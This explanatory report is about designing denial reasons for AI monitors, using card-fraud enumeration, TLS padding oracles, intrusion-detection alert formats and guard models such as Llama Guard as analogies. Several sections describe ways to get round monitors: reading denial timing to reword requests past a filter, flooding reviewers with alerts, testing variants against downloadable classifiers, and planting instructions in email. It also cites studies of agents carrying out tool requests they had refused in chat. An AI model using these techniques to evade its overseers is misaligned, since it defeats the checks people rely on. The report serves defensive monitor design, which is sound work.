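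Most of the websites limited attempts, usually to between 6 and 10, but didn't share their counts. The researchers tested the attack on their own cards and found all the missing details of their Visa cards. Mastercard's network detected the guessing after fewer than 10 attempts, even when they were spread across websites, because it could connect them centrally. Websites with 3D Secure were similarly protected because the issuer saw every attempt on the card. A limit therefore has to count all guesses at the same secret, in this case a card's details, across every website.

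The researchers told Visa and 36 of the websites about the problem. Four weeks later, 28 of the 36 had changed nothing, six had added delays or limits on attempts, and two had started checking the address. Ali and colleagues point out that checking the address may have weakened the payment system as a whole, because it created new places to test guesses about addresses. They propose that either all merchants should check the same fields or a central party should see all attempts. Merchants had reasons to resist 3D Secure, which cost money and put customers off. The paper cites an industry estimate that up to 43% of US customers abandoned their purchase when they reached its login screen.

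The industry calls this kind of guessing "enumeration." The weakness the study found in Visa's network is now gone, or at least reduced. The spring edition of Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) describes a system that uses generative AI to identify enumeration across the network. Visa then warns the affected merchants and helps them block the worst attacks.

Visa's latest figures (2026), published on 18 November, cover January to June 2026. Enumeration rose 35% worldwide from a year earlier, and Visa blocked three times as many enumeration transactions as in the previous six months. Fraud losses from card details obtained this way fell by 21.4%, after falling 16% in the second half of 2025 compared with the same period of 2024, according to Help Net Security's *The new economics of fraud*. These are Visa's own percentages, given without totals, so they don't show how much fraud remains.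 But they fit the Newcastle diagnosis that a network that sees all the attempts can reduce the harm even while attempts increase. Better authentication and wider use of tokens probably helped too.

Guessing and theft can also be far apart in time. The fall edition of Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) linked 85% to 93% of the accounts in stolen card data from two criminal marketplaces to enumeration at least 12 months earlier. A limit that resets after 30 days would have stopped counting those attempts long before anyone sold or used the cards. An operator who wants to connect probing with later misuse needs to keep reason records for much longer than the denial limit requires.

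### How two error messages revealed encrypted text

TLS is the protocol that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. Many of its older ciphers worked on blocks of a fixed size, so the sender filled the last block with padding, extra bytes in a set pattern that the receiver later removed. Before adding the padding, the sender attached an integrity code, a value computed from the message and a secret key, which let the receiver detect any alteration. The sender encrypted everything last, so the receiver decrypted the message first, then checked the padding, and then checked the integrity code.

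An altered message could fail either check. SSL 3.0 had used the same error for both failures, but its successor, TLS 1.0, used a separate error for each.

Vaudenay's 2002 paper *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* showed why the distinction was dangerous. An outsider who intercepts an encrypted message can't read it, but can alter it and send it to the receiver. With CBC encryption, some alterations change the decrypted text in a predictable way. The integrity check still catches the alteration, but if the error reveals that the padding was valid, the outsider learns how the altered text ends. Since they know what they changed, they also learn something about the original text. By repeating this with enough altered messages, they can recover the whole message without the key.

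A block of eight bytes has about 18 billion billion possible values, too many to guess. The padding error lets the outsider work out one byte at a time, and each byte has only 256 possible values. On average, Vaudenay's method needs 128 answers per byte, or 1,024 for the block. The expiry date and the security code became easy to guess for the same reason, but the reduction in guesses is much larger here.

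TLS was partly protected because it encrypted its error messages and ended the session at the first padding error, in effect a denial limit of one. Vaudenay considered the attack "not so practical" against TLS because of that limit. WTLS, a version for early mobile phones, was much more exposed because it sent padding errors unencrypted and often let the session continue.

Sending no error message did not guarantee safety either. In IPsec, which encrypts traffic at a lower level of the network, a receiver that found bad padding discarded the message and logged the error without replying. Vaudenay argued that an outsider might still learn whether the padding was valid from the receiver's inactivity or from what an auditor did after reading the log.

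### One error, two response times

*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.2* (Dierks and Rescorla, 2008) required receivers to report bad padding as a failed integrity check and banned the separate padding error. One passage in the previous version had still allowed that error, and Hoenes (2006), in *RFC Errata*, reported the passage as a mistake. Mozilla's encryption library still sent the separate error on TLS 1.0 connections after the ban, according to a bug report by briansmith, *NSS should not send the decryption_failed alert*.

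The merger barely affected honest users because, as Dierks and Rescorla explain, this error should never occur in correctly working software unless the network has corrupted a message. Card declines are much harder to make vague because honest customers often get them.

The receiver could still reveal which check had failed by how quickly it answered. If it stopped as soon as it found bad padding, it skipped the integrity check and sent the error sooner. Researchers had already used this difference in an attack, so the new standard required receivers to take essentially the same time in both cases. It recommended computing the integrity code even when the padding was wrong. Dierks and Rescorla acknowledged this left a "small timing channel", but believed it was too small to exploit.

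In 2013, AlFardan and Paterson showed in *Lucky Thirteen* that the remaining timing difference was large enough to recover encrypted text. When the padding is invalid, the receiver can't tell where the message ends and the padding begins. The standard suggested treating the padding as empty, which makes the receiver compute the integrity code over a slightly longer text. The computation handles text in chunks, so a few extra bytes usually don't change the time it takes. But at certain lengths they require one more chunk, which takes a few hundred clock cycles, or about a ten-millionth of a second. The attack is named after the 13 bytes of header information that help to produce those lengths.

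Such a small difference is hard to measure over a network. In its simplest form, the attack needed about 8.4 million sessions to recover one block, with the attacker on the same local network as the target. Under more favourable conditions, it needed about 8,200 sessions per byte. Ending the session after every error didn't stop it, because some applications automatically reconnect and resend the same password or login cookie. AlFardan and Paterson didn't consider the attack in that form a significant danger to ordinary users, but they expected attacks to improve.

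AlFardan and Paterson found that adding a random delay to each answer is an ineffective fix because an attacker can average the delays out. If the random delays have a standard deviation 100 times as large as the difference the receiver wants to hide, averaging 40,000 answers reduces the noise by a factor of 200, to half the size of that difference. More answers reduce it further, so random delays slow the attack but don't remove the information.

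Two years earlier, Paterson and two colleagues had published a proof that this part of TLS was secure. The proof assumed that an attacker couldn't discover why decryption had failed. Real implementations broke that assumption even when they followed the standard's advice.

The lasting solution was to remove the separate checks. ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013) explains that TLS had applied encryption and authentication in the wrong order, so the receiver had to process the padding before checking whether the message was genuine. AlFardan and Paterson recommended newer ciphers that combine decryption and authentication. These return either the message or a single error, so there is no separate padding result to hide. TLS 1.3, which has since replaced TLS 1.2, accepts only ciphers of this kind.

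### Matching time, cost and later behaviour

Merging two reason codes hides the difference only if the subject can't infer it some other way. AI monitors are especially likely to reveal it through timing, because operators often put a fast check in front of a slow one. Suppose a word filter takes 20 milliseconds and a language model takes two seconds, and both return "denied". A fast denial must come from the filter. The subject can reword its request until the denials become slow, which shows that the request has passed the filter.

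The operator could run both checks on every request, which is essentially what TLS 1.2 required, but would then pay for a model call even when the filter alone could have stopped the request. Sending every denial at a fixed time after the request arrives avoids that expense, but that time has to be longer than the slowest check takes, and honest users whose requests are denied have to wait too.

Fees can also reveal the reason for a decline. Visa charges for the first retry after a category 1 decline, but not until the 21st retry after other declines. A merchant that received a merged code and retried once could tell from its bill whether the decline was category 1. A charge for refused AI requests would also reveal the reason for a refusal if the charge depended on that reason, and an agent might see it within seconds.

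The operator's response after a refusal is the hardest part to disguise, because operators often use different codes so that they can treat cases differently. A shop may show the same message for a mistyped expiry date and a stolen card, then let the customer try again only in the first case. Anyone who makes a second attempt can tell the two apart. The shop could let both customers try again and refuse the stolen card each time, but then it has to handle more attempts from thieves.

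Merging therefore works best for codes that lead to the same treatment, such as two kinds of invalid card that a merchant should never retry. If the subject can see that the treatments differ, it will eventually work out which code applied. For instance, an operator who wants agents to retry after an outage, but not after a judgement of danger, gains little by returning the same generic denial for both.

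## Intrusion detection: alert formats written for the defender

An intrusion-detection system, which watches computers or networks for signs of attack, sends its reasons to the defender instead of the suspect. A single alert can therefore contain the suspect's identity, the kind of attack and the system's confidence, whereas card declines and encryption errors had to become vaguer because attackers could read them. The detection system is the monitor here, and whoever caused the activity is the subject. The enforcement point may be a firewall, which blocks network traffic, or software that disables accounts.

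*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two main strategies. Signature detection compares activity with patterns of known attacks, so it tends to miss new ones. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a particular user or computer. It can catch new attacks, but an attacker may gradually train the system to treat the attack as normal.

Many organisations run several detection systems, and each records the same attack differently. A system that reads network traffic records addresses and ports, while one that reads a server's logs records users and programs. If every product also uses its own format, it's hard to tell at a central console whether two alerts describe one attack. *The Intrusion Detection Message Exchange Format (IDMEF)* (Debar, Curry and Feinstein, 2007) proposed a common format to solve this. In IDMEF, an "analyzer"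 detects the event and sends an alert to a "manager", which collects alerts from many analyzers.

### One alert, field by field

One of the IDMEF examples concerns a user who takes full control of a computer through a bug in "eject", a small Unix program for removing disks. The user gives the program more data than it has room for, and the computer runs the excess as code. The alert contains the following:

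| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Analyzer | Identifier of the system that detected the attack |
| Source | The computer's own console; spoofed: no |
| Target | The same computer; decoy: no; user number 456, now acting as administrator; the eject program and the data it received |
| Classification | "Unauthorized administrative access" |
| Reference | The vendor's own name for the attack and a link to its description |
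| Impact | Severity: high; completion: succeeded; type: admin |
| Action taken | Paged someone, disabled the user "fred" and logged fred out |
| Confidence | High |

The classification serves as the reason code. It is one of the few required fields in every alert, along with the analyzer and the time. A reference can also point to a public catalogue such as CVE, which gives each known software flaw a number that all vendors can use.

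The last three rows make up the assessment, which records separately how bad the event was, what the system did about it and how sure the system was. Software can then, for example, page someone at night only for attacks that succeeded. The confidence can be a number or a word. A number should be the probability that an attack occurred, given the data. A system with only a rough rule of thumb should use "low", "medium" or "high" instead.

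The action field has fixed categories such as "block-installed", but the name of the disabled account appears only in free text. To restore the account after a false alert, a program would have to parse "disabled user (fred)" or work out that fred is user 456.

IDMEF also defines a heartbeat, a message that an analyzer can send every ten minutes or every hour to show that it is still running. Without one, the manager can't distinguish a quiet network from a broken analyzer. An AI monitor that reports only its denials has the same problem.

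### Why IDMEF didn't become the common format

IDMEF didn't become a universal standard. When a newer format moved to the Linux Foundation in 2024, the foundation still complained in its announcement of "the absence of a standard format" for security logs and alerts.

One likely reason is that IDMEF was not published as a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, closed the working group before approving the format. It then published IDMEF as an experiment and warned that the document was not a candidate for any level of standard.

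More seriously, IDMEF specified where to put the reason but not what it means. Debar and colleagues considered naming vulnerabilities extremely difficult and subjective, so each vendor chose its own names for alerts. Even their own examples are inconsistent. Two of them call the same attack "Teardrop detected" and "Teardrop". Two others use "Portscan" for different events, a single connection to a forbidden service and an actual scan of hundreds of ports. A program that matched alerts by name would fail to connect the two Teardrop alerts and would treat the two Portscan alerts as the same kind of event. The references help with the Teardrop alerts, since both cite the same entry in a public database.

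Confidence values had a similar weakness. Debar and colleagues warn that different analyzers may calculate them differently, so a manager often shouldn't compare them. A rule such as "block everything above 0.9" could be cautious with one product but block too readily with another. A common format would have let customers mix products freely, but vendors probably had little reason to make their own easy to replace.

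### What current formats keep and change

*The Incident Detection Message Exchange Format version 2 (IDMEFv2)* (Lehmann and Andrejak, 2026) extends the format to physical break-ins, outages and natural hazards. The draft of 24 October 2026 has a long fixed list of alert categories, which addresses the naming problem. Confidence is now a number from 0 to 1. A new "cause" field distinguishes malicious acts from human error and malfunction, and a reviewer can change an alert's status to "FalsePositive". Alerts can also link to earlier ones and carry a digital signature that reveals tampering.

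The draft also drops the action taken from the main alert fields, and one of its sample descriptions, "Cryptoware WannaCry blocked on pegasus server", records the block in free text. IDMEFv2 is still a proposal by individuals. Lehmann's April 2026 draft proposed it as a full standard, but the October draft proposes only experimental status. Eight European research projects have used IDMEFv2.

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) has much more industry support. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports more than 1,280 contributors from 200 organisations. OCSF covers ordinary logs as well as alerts, which it calls "detection findings". Google Cloud's software began supporting these findings in September 2025, according to the company's *Change log for OCSF*.

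OCSF keeps severity and confidence separate and adds a "disposition" field for the outcome, such as "blocked". Query's *Detection Finding*, a vendor's guide to the fields, lists confidence both as a level, which can be "unknown", and as a score. OCSF also numbers event types, so software doesn't have to match names. Tenzir's *Detection Finding* explains that an event's type number is its class number times 100 plus its activity number. An agent's tool call in class 6003 with activity 1 therefore has type 600301.

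AWS expected the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, to ratify OCSF as an international standard by June 2026. But the ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026) does not list OCSF among the standards approved at that month's meeting. OCSF's status was still unsettled in August, when the ITU received a proposal for a tenth revision of the text and a Russian submission about "critical issues" in it. Companies can use OCSF without ratification.

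Both formats can also carry labels from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that the US nonprofit MITRE maintains. Each technique has a number, such as T1068 for exploiting a software flaw to gain higher privileges, which fits the eject attack. The label means the same thing whichever product sends it. However, it describes the attacker's method and not the rule that fired, so an auditor can't use it to find which rule to fix. The labels also don't suit events without an attacker. If an AI agent emails the wrong file by mistake, it isn't using an attack technique, and IDMEFv2's "cause" field would describe the event better.

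Several formats now have fields for AI. OCSF version 1.8.0, released in March 2026, can record which model was involved, how many tokens (pieces of text) it processed and the roles in a conversation. An extension from OWASP, a software-security nonprofit, identifies the actor in an event as an "AI Agent". Microsoft's security product Sentinel has a schema for agent events, because each agent platform otherwise logs them in its own format. Cisco publishes a fixed list of audit actions that includes "guardrail-block" and "approval-denied". These additions help the defender reconstruct what an agent did, but "guardrail-block" is only a verdict, so the operator still needs its own reason taxonomy to record why the monitor blocked the action.

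### The blocked email as an alert

The blocked email at the start of this report combined sensitive data with untrusted outside text. An operator could record it like this, with invented values:

| Field | Value | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Mail monitor, version 12 | IDMEF |
| Source | Agent 17, acting for user 2031 | IDMEF and OWASP |
| Source misled by an outsider | Unknown | IDMEF's "spoofed" |
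| Target | Email tool, one external recipient | IDMEF |
| Reason code | SENSITIVE_DATA_WITH_UNTRUSTED_INPUT | IDMEFv2's category |
| ATT&CK technique | T1048, sending data out over an alternative protocol | IDMEFv2 |
| Severity | High | IDMEF and OCSF |
| Completion | Failed | IDMEF |
| Disposition | Blocked | OCSF |
| Confidence | 0.80 | All three formats |
| Related alerts | Two earlier denials in the same session | IDMEFv2 |
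| Status | Incident, awaiting review | IDMEFv2 |

The third row matters most for agents. An attacker on a network can disguise the source of traffic by forging its address, and an outsider can similarly disguise the source of an agent's action by planting an instruction that the agent follows. If the monitor can't determine whether this happened, it should record the source as "unknown", so that nobody blames the user by default.

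IDMEF lets an analyzer omit "completion" if it cannot determine whether an attack succeeded. The "unknown" value for side effects in the LangChain proposal serves the same purpose.

IDMEF has no field for what the subject was told, since the subject isn't supposed to receive the alert. An AI operator should add such a field. Otherwise an auditor who sees the agent change its wording after a denial can't tell whether the denial notice prompted the change.

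### Why a code needs a confidence value

Even a very accurate system produces many false alerts when attacks are rare. Axelsson imagines a small office whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, make 20 intrusive records per million. Suppose the system flags 70% of these and has a false positive rate of 0.00001, meaning that it flags one harmless record in 100,000:

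- True alerts: 20 × 0.7 = 14
- False alerts: 999,980 × 0.00001 ≈ 10
- Share of alerts that are true: 14 ÷ (14 + 10) ≈ 58%

The share falls quickly as the false positive rate rises:

| False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 14 | 10 | 58% |
| 0.0001 | 14 | 100 | 12% |
| 0.001 | 14 | 1,000 | 1.4% |
| 0.01 | 14 | 10,000 | 0.14% |

A higher detection rate helps little. If the system in the first row caught every intrusive record, the share would rise only to 67%. Axelsson compared these requirements with published tests and found that several systems had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. Those tests are more than 25 years old, but the arithmetic applies to any monitor that looks for rare events.

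Software that receives only a code can't tell which row of the table applies. Whether it should act depends on how likely the alert is to be true and how much harm a mistake would do. In the first row, there are 10 false alerts for every 14 true ones, so acting on every alert is worthwhile if each correct response prevents at least 0.71 times the harm a wrong one causes. In the third row, the threshold is 71 times. Blocking a single email might meet the first threshold, but suspending a customer's account might not.

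A confidence value can also separate alerts that share a code. Suppose that, of the 24 alerts in the first row, ten have a confidence of 0.9 and nine of those are true. The other 14 have a confidence of about 0.36 and five of those are true. The operator could respond automatically to the first group and send the second to a person, which would reduce the number of wrong automatic responses from ten to one.

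This works only if the confidence value accounts for how rare attacks are. In a laboratory test where half the records are intrusive, more than 99.99% of the same system's alerts would be true. If its developers based the confidence value on that test, every alert in the office would look almost certain to be true. The operator can check the value against reviewed cases, where about nine in ten alerts with a confidence of 0.9 should be true.

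Another option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alert is costly while ignoring alerts makes the system useless, and it proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond. With a false positive rate of 0.001, a single alert is correct only 1.4% of the time, but two independent alerts about the same activity would be correct about 91% of the time. Real alerts are often not independent, because a harmless backup program can trigger the same rule every night. Waiting also gives a real intruder more time. An AI monitor that can hold an email for a few minutes has less of this problem, because the email isn't sent during the wait.

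### How attackers exploit alerts they never see

Attacks often move faster than staff can read alerts, so many defenders automate their responses. When an alert matches a rule, software may block an address, disable an account or disconnect a computer. Hiding the alert from the attacker doesn't prevent abuse, because the attacker only needs to trigger the alert. A visible response, such as a sudden loss of access, can also reveal that there was an alert.

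An attacker can flood the defender with false alerts by sending large amounts of harmless traffic that matches a known signature. If staff review 100 alerts a day at random and the attacker adds 10,000, a real alert has about a 1% chance of being read. Staff may also stop taking alerts seriously. Axelsson mentions advice from 1948 that burglars should tackle an alarm during normal working hours, when guards are more used to false alarms. An AI agent could wear down its human reviewers in the same way, without anyone planning it, if every blocked action led to an approval request.

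The usual defence is to group similar alerts. IDMEFv2 has a field that lists what the grouped alerts have in common, so 10,000 copies can take up one line in the queue. But an attacker may hide a real attack in the group, so the software should keep every original alert and separate out any with an unusual target or a successful outcome. The defender can also limit how much of the queue one source may fill and treat a sudden surge as an incident in itself. Source limits are weak if the attacker can forge many sources, so the defender should also group alerts by target and signature.

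Attackers can also direct the response at an innocent party. Some network traffic doesn't need a reply, so the sender can put someone else's address on it. If a firewall blocks every address in an alert, an attacker can make a company cut off its own customer or supplier. The IDMEF example of a "ping of death", an attack that uses a malformed network message, marks the source as spoofed. Software that read the address but ignored this mark would block the wrong computer. The teardrop example leaves the mark out, which means "unknown". Software shouldn't treat that as proof the address is genuine.

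AI agents create a new version of this attack. If an operator suspends any user whose agent makes three forbidden attempts, an outsider could get a user suspended by sending them an email with hidden instructions that make the agent attempt forbidden actions. A denial limit is safer if it stops only the current task and calls a human, because the outsider can then interrupt the user's work but not take away their account.

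Automatic responses should stop the action first and punish the apparent source only if there is evidence that an outsider can't easily forge. On a network, a completed two-way connection is better evidence than the address on a single message. For an agent, the operator needs to know whether the instruction came from the user or from outside text. Mistakes do less damage if blocks are temporary, if there is a list of essential services that software may never block automatically, and if appeals are quick.

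Finally, attackers can study published signatures offline. Axelsson argues that vendors can't keep signatures secret once they sell their products, and that skilled attackers will vary their methods to avoid them. An attacker who has a copy of the product can test variations on their own computer until one produces no alert. The defender sees none of these attempts, so a denial limit can't count them. Attackers can do the same with safety classifiers that anyone can download.

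Broader signatures catch more variations but also flag more harmless activity. In the office example, suppose a broader signature raises detection from 70% to 90% but doubles the false positive rate to 0.00002. It would then produce 18 true alerts and 20 false ones, and the share of true alerts would fall from 58% to 47%. Defenders can also test variations before attackers use them, and add private rules suited to their own systems. An attacker can discover private rules only by trying things on the live system, where each failed attempt can raise an alert and count towards a limit.

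## Safety classifiers with hazard codes: Llama Guard and its successors

A guard model is a language model that judges whether a conversation breaks a safety policy. Developers run one alongside a chatbot to screen users' requests, the chatbot's answers or both. When the guard finds a violation, it also names the category, which serves as a reason code. Many guards are free to download along with their lists of categories, so an attacker can study them offline, as with published intrusion signatures.

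### From a conversation to a code

Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe an input with four parts: an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, a numbered list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and the required output format. The model outputs either "safe" or "unsafe". If the output is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories.

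In one Llama Guard example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard classifies the user's message as "safe" and the chatbot's reply as "unsafe", with the code O3 for criminal planning.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text. Because the guard's first token is either "safe" or "unsafe", the probability of "unsafe" can serve as a score. The application flags the message if the score is above a threshold. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes the same scoring method for a later version.

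This score applies only to the verdict, so a score of 0.9 indicates that the content is probably unsafe, but not that O3 is the right category. To score each category separately, the developer can run the guard once per category, with only that category in the list.

The format has no value for "no decision". In a test of *HazardAuditor* (2026), a guard for agents that operate computers, software could read 99.89% of the outputs, which left about 7 of the 6,400 queries without a usable verdict. The enforcement point should give such failures their own code.

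### How S10 came to mean something else

The first Llama Guard had six categories. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, then drew up a broader list. It had 13 hazards when *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) presented it. Meta based its newer codes on this list. The table compares an older page of Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* with Meta's current documentation.

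| Code | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Violent crimes | Violent crimes |
| S2 | Non-violent crimes | Non-violent crimes |
| S3 | Sex crimes | Sex crimes |
| S4 | Child exploitation | Child exploitation |
| S5 | Specialized advice | Defamation |
| S6 | Privacy | Specialized advice |
| S7 | Intellectual property | Privacy |
| S8 | Indiscriminate weapons | Intellectual property |
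| S9 | Hate | Indiscriminate weapons |
| S10 | Self-harm | Hate |
| S11 | Sexual content | Self-harm |
| S12 | – | Sexual content |
| S13 | – | Elections |
| S14 | – | Code interpreter abuse |

When Meta updated Llama Guard, it inserted defamation at S5, which raised the number of every later category by one. Suppose a site for adult fiction ignored S11 (sexual content) and showed a crisis line for S10 (suicide and self-harm). If its developers upgraded Llama Guard without changing their own software, the site would ignore messages about suicide and show the crisis line to people posting hate. Category names are safer than numbers here. The software vendor Akka's *Hazard reference* uses keys such as "ailuminate:violent_crimes", which also identify the taxonomy.

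The MLCommons list has changed too. The consortium's current benchmark, *AILuminate*, has 12 hazards and groups elections with financial, health and legal advice under "specialized advice". Llama Guard's "specialized advice" label therefore covers less than the benchmark's.

Llama Guard 4 came out in April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, and Meta's documentation still lists it as the latest version. Meta may not release a fifth, since it has moved from open Llama models to a proprietary line called Muse, as VentureBeat reports. Within one generation, a code can work better in some models than others. Meta didn't optimise the smallest Llama Guard 3 for S14, so a log may lack S14 codes only because the operator chose the small model.

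### What an application does with the code

A pharmacy's chatbot might use these settings, which are invented:

| Code | Action | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| S4, child exploitation | Block, keep the record and alert a specialist | 0.2 |
| S11, self-harm | Show crisis contacts and keep the conversation open | 0.3 |
| S14, code interpreter abuse | Stop the code but continue the conversation | 0.5 |
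| S6, specialized advice | Pass the question to a pharmacist | 0.8 |

The thresholds are low for categories where a miss would be worst. S6 has a high threshold because a pharmacy's customers are supposed to ask about medicine. Llama Guard would need four separate runs to apply these thresholds, since its ordinary score doesn't distinguish between categories.

*YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a newer guard from Alibaba, produces all the scores in one run. It was trained to output the category code as its first token, such as "mc" for malicious code or "sec" for safe, so the application can read the probability of every code at that point. Under the published rule, the application takes the most likely code and flags the text if that code's probability reaches the threshold for its category.

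This rule has a weakness when categories overlap. Suppose the guard gives a message to a classmate a probability of 0.36 for threats, 0.34 for cyberbullying and 0.30 for safe. With a threshold of 0.5 for every category, the application lets the message through, even though the total probability that it is unsafe is 0.70. An operator can avoid this by basing the verdict on the sum of the unsafe probabilities and only then choosing a code.

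### Fixed lists, run-time policies and hybrids

A guard with a fixed taxonomy learns its categories in training. Llama Guard is similar, but its input includes the category definitions, so the operator can edit them. Inan and colleagues shuffled the category numbers during training so that the model wouldn't memorise them. They also removed violated categories from some examples and changed the correct answer to "safe". The guard therefore learned to apply whatever list it receives, and an auditor who finds O3 in a log can't interpret it without the list the operator sent.

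Standard definitions can also differ between sources. In the model card reproduced in Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, S3 includes prostitution and S6 includes claims that dangerous activities are safe. The definitions in Meta's documentation mention neither.

Operators of gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable model from OpenAI, supply their own policy at run time. This suits rules that change often or that no general list would contain. But operators have to write a clear policy themselves, and two operators may use the same code for different things.

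YuFeng-XGuard combines both designs. It has 28 built-in codes whose meanings it learned in training. An operator can also add rules to the input that widen or narrow a category, or create a new one with a single-letter code. For example, an operator can limit "med", which normally covers unqualified medical advice, to texts that encourage readers to buy prescription drugs through unofficial channels.

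Lin and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks of their own. When they added new rules for an online marketplace, YuFeng-XGuard caught 84% of the violations and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 64%, and 99% of each model's flags were correct. Both models were less precise when the scope of existing categories changed. YuFeng-XGuard caught 89% of the violations, but only 65% of its flags were correct, while gpt-oss-safeguard caught 95% and only 52% of its flags were correct. An operator who redefines a built-in code should therefore expect many false positives. One possible reason is that the model still partly applies the definition from its training.

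New rules also produce borderline cases. In one demonstration, a marketplace banned many goods, including hunting tools. A seller asked for advertising points for a mousetrap that could also catch weasels, and the guard applied the new code with a confidence of 0.67. Whether the seller gets the text depends on the operator's threshold.

| Design | What keeps a code stable | What the audit record needs | Comparison over time |
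|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed taxonomy | The model version | Model version and category list | Good until the next version |
| Policy at run time | Only the operator's own discipline | The full policy text | Poor unless policies have versions |
| Hybrid | The model version, for codes that nobody has redefined | Model version and every added rule | Good for untouched codes |

An operator who narrows "med" should give the narrower rule a new code, so that counts for the old code stay comparable. The operator can also run a fixed set of reviewed cases through both versions of the guard to see how much of a change in the counts comes from the guard rather than from users.

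YuFeng-XGuard can also write an explanation, but only after choosing the code, so the explanation can't influence the verdict. When Lin and colleagues made an early version explain first, its accuracy fell in all eight groups of tests. Further training mostly reversed the drop, but they kept putting the code first, which is faster.

### Is the code as reliable as the verdict?

A guard can correctly flag a message and give the wrong reason. Inan and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 means the guard finds every violation without flagging anything harmless. On their own test of users' messages, the verdict scored 0.945, while individual categories ranged from 0.944 for controlled substances to 0.692 for sexual content. Some of these figures rest on very little data. The whole collection had 89 user messages about self-harm, and only a quarter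 of it went into the test.

Llama Guard's verdict also scored 0.847 on messages that OpenAI had labelled with different categories, close to the 0.856 of OpenAI's own moderation tool. The category codes transferred much less well. Their scores were lower because a correct "unsafe" with the wrong category counted as an error, and OpenAI separates hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence, whereas Llama Guard had one category for all three.

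Overlapping categories within a list cause similar problems. The first Llama Guard had a rule that criminal planning applied only if no other category fitted. The S code definitions have no such rule. A question about building a car bomb for a terrorist attack fits both S1, which includes terrorism, and S9, which includes powerful explosives. The application will probably block the question whether the guard lists one code or both, but an auditor's count of weapons requests will miss it if the guard lists only S1.

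A guard with high average accuracy can still perform badly in some categories. HazardAuditor reached 89% accuracy on a dataset with an unfamiliar taxonomy, where it caught 97% of requests for malicious code but only 43% of those involving resource abuse. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested Llama Guard 4 on images under two sets of policies. From one set to the other, its accuracy rose from 35% to 91% on nudity and sexual content but fell from 50% to 5% on privacy. A single accuracy figure for a category is therefore a poor guide to how the guard will perform under another operator's policy.

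Llama Guard 4's model card reports that the guard catches 69% of unsafe English answers, with a false positive rate of 11%. If 1% of a chatbot's answers were unsafe and these rates held in ordinary use, only about 6% of the flags would be correct. The figures are averages over S1 to S13, so they exclude S14, the only code written for tool use. According to the card, judging defamation, intellectual property and election violations may also require up-to-date facts. For example, a guard often can't tell from the text alone whether a damaging claim about someone is false.

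Some harmful messages fit no category. *ProGuard* (2025) removed half the categories from several taxonomies and tested whether guards could recognise that a harmful message now fell outside the list. Most did so unreliably. The S codes have no "other" category, so a guard that uses them has to give such a message the nearest code or label it safe.

Different taxonomies also make products hard to compare. Meta's model card omits rival guards for this reason, and *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) also avoids scoring them against each other. Lin and colleagues compared verdicts across many benchmarks and found that Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama Guard 3, although it did better in Meta's own tests. Both results could be right, since each benchmark has a different threshold for what counts as unsafe.

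### Why content categories miss attacks on agents

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, July 2026) tested Llama Guard 3 8B as a check on the actions of AI agents. On 60 hand-picked tool calls, the model flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the acceptable calls. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which outsiders plant instructions in material that an agent reads, it flagged only 54% of the planted instructions and wrongly blocked 10% of the users' genuine tasks.

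The second test had only 35 planted instructions. The guard caught 19, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 70%. The test also used only the text of the instructions, without the tool calls or the earlier conversation. Still, the drop makes sense, because content categories describe what a text is about, while the harm in an agent's action often depends on who asked for it. For example, "Send $500 to this account" contains no violence, hate or sexual content, but following it would be theft if it came from a stranger's email rather than from the owner of the money.

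Another of Ray's experiments isolates the effect of this missing information. Ray made two versions of each of 123 tool calls, with the same action and wording, but with the instruction coming from the user in one and from untrusted tool output in the other. A monitor that sees only the action cannot distinguish them. When Ray included the source, a 7-billion-parameter general-purpose model rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and gave both versions the same score in the other 108. Including the source therefore helps only if the monitor is capable enough to use it.

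The codes are a poor fit for the blocked email from the start of this report. S7 might apply if the email contained private details about a person, but it wouldn't apply to a confidential price list. No S code covers the influence of untrusted text, and S14 covers only attempts to abuse software that runs code. Meta's separate classifier for planted instructions, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, returns a score without a hazard code. An operator who combines the two classifiers still has to create codes for problems such as an unapproved recipient or an instruction from the wrong source.

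The agent's own safety training may not fill the gap. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models with 2,304 prompts and found that they sometimes refused a request in conversation but carried it out when they had tools. In the worst cases, they carried out 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found the same kind of mismatch in every model it tested.

### What scores reveal that labels don't

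Some moderation services return numbers as well as labels. Inan and colleagues report that in 2023 OpenAI's service gave a probability for each of eleven categories. If it rounded these to two decimal places, each answer could carry up to 73 bits of information. Llama Guard can return any combination of its 14 codes, so its answer carries at most 14 bits. YuFeng-XGuard returns one of 29 labels, which carries at most about 4.9 bits.

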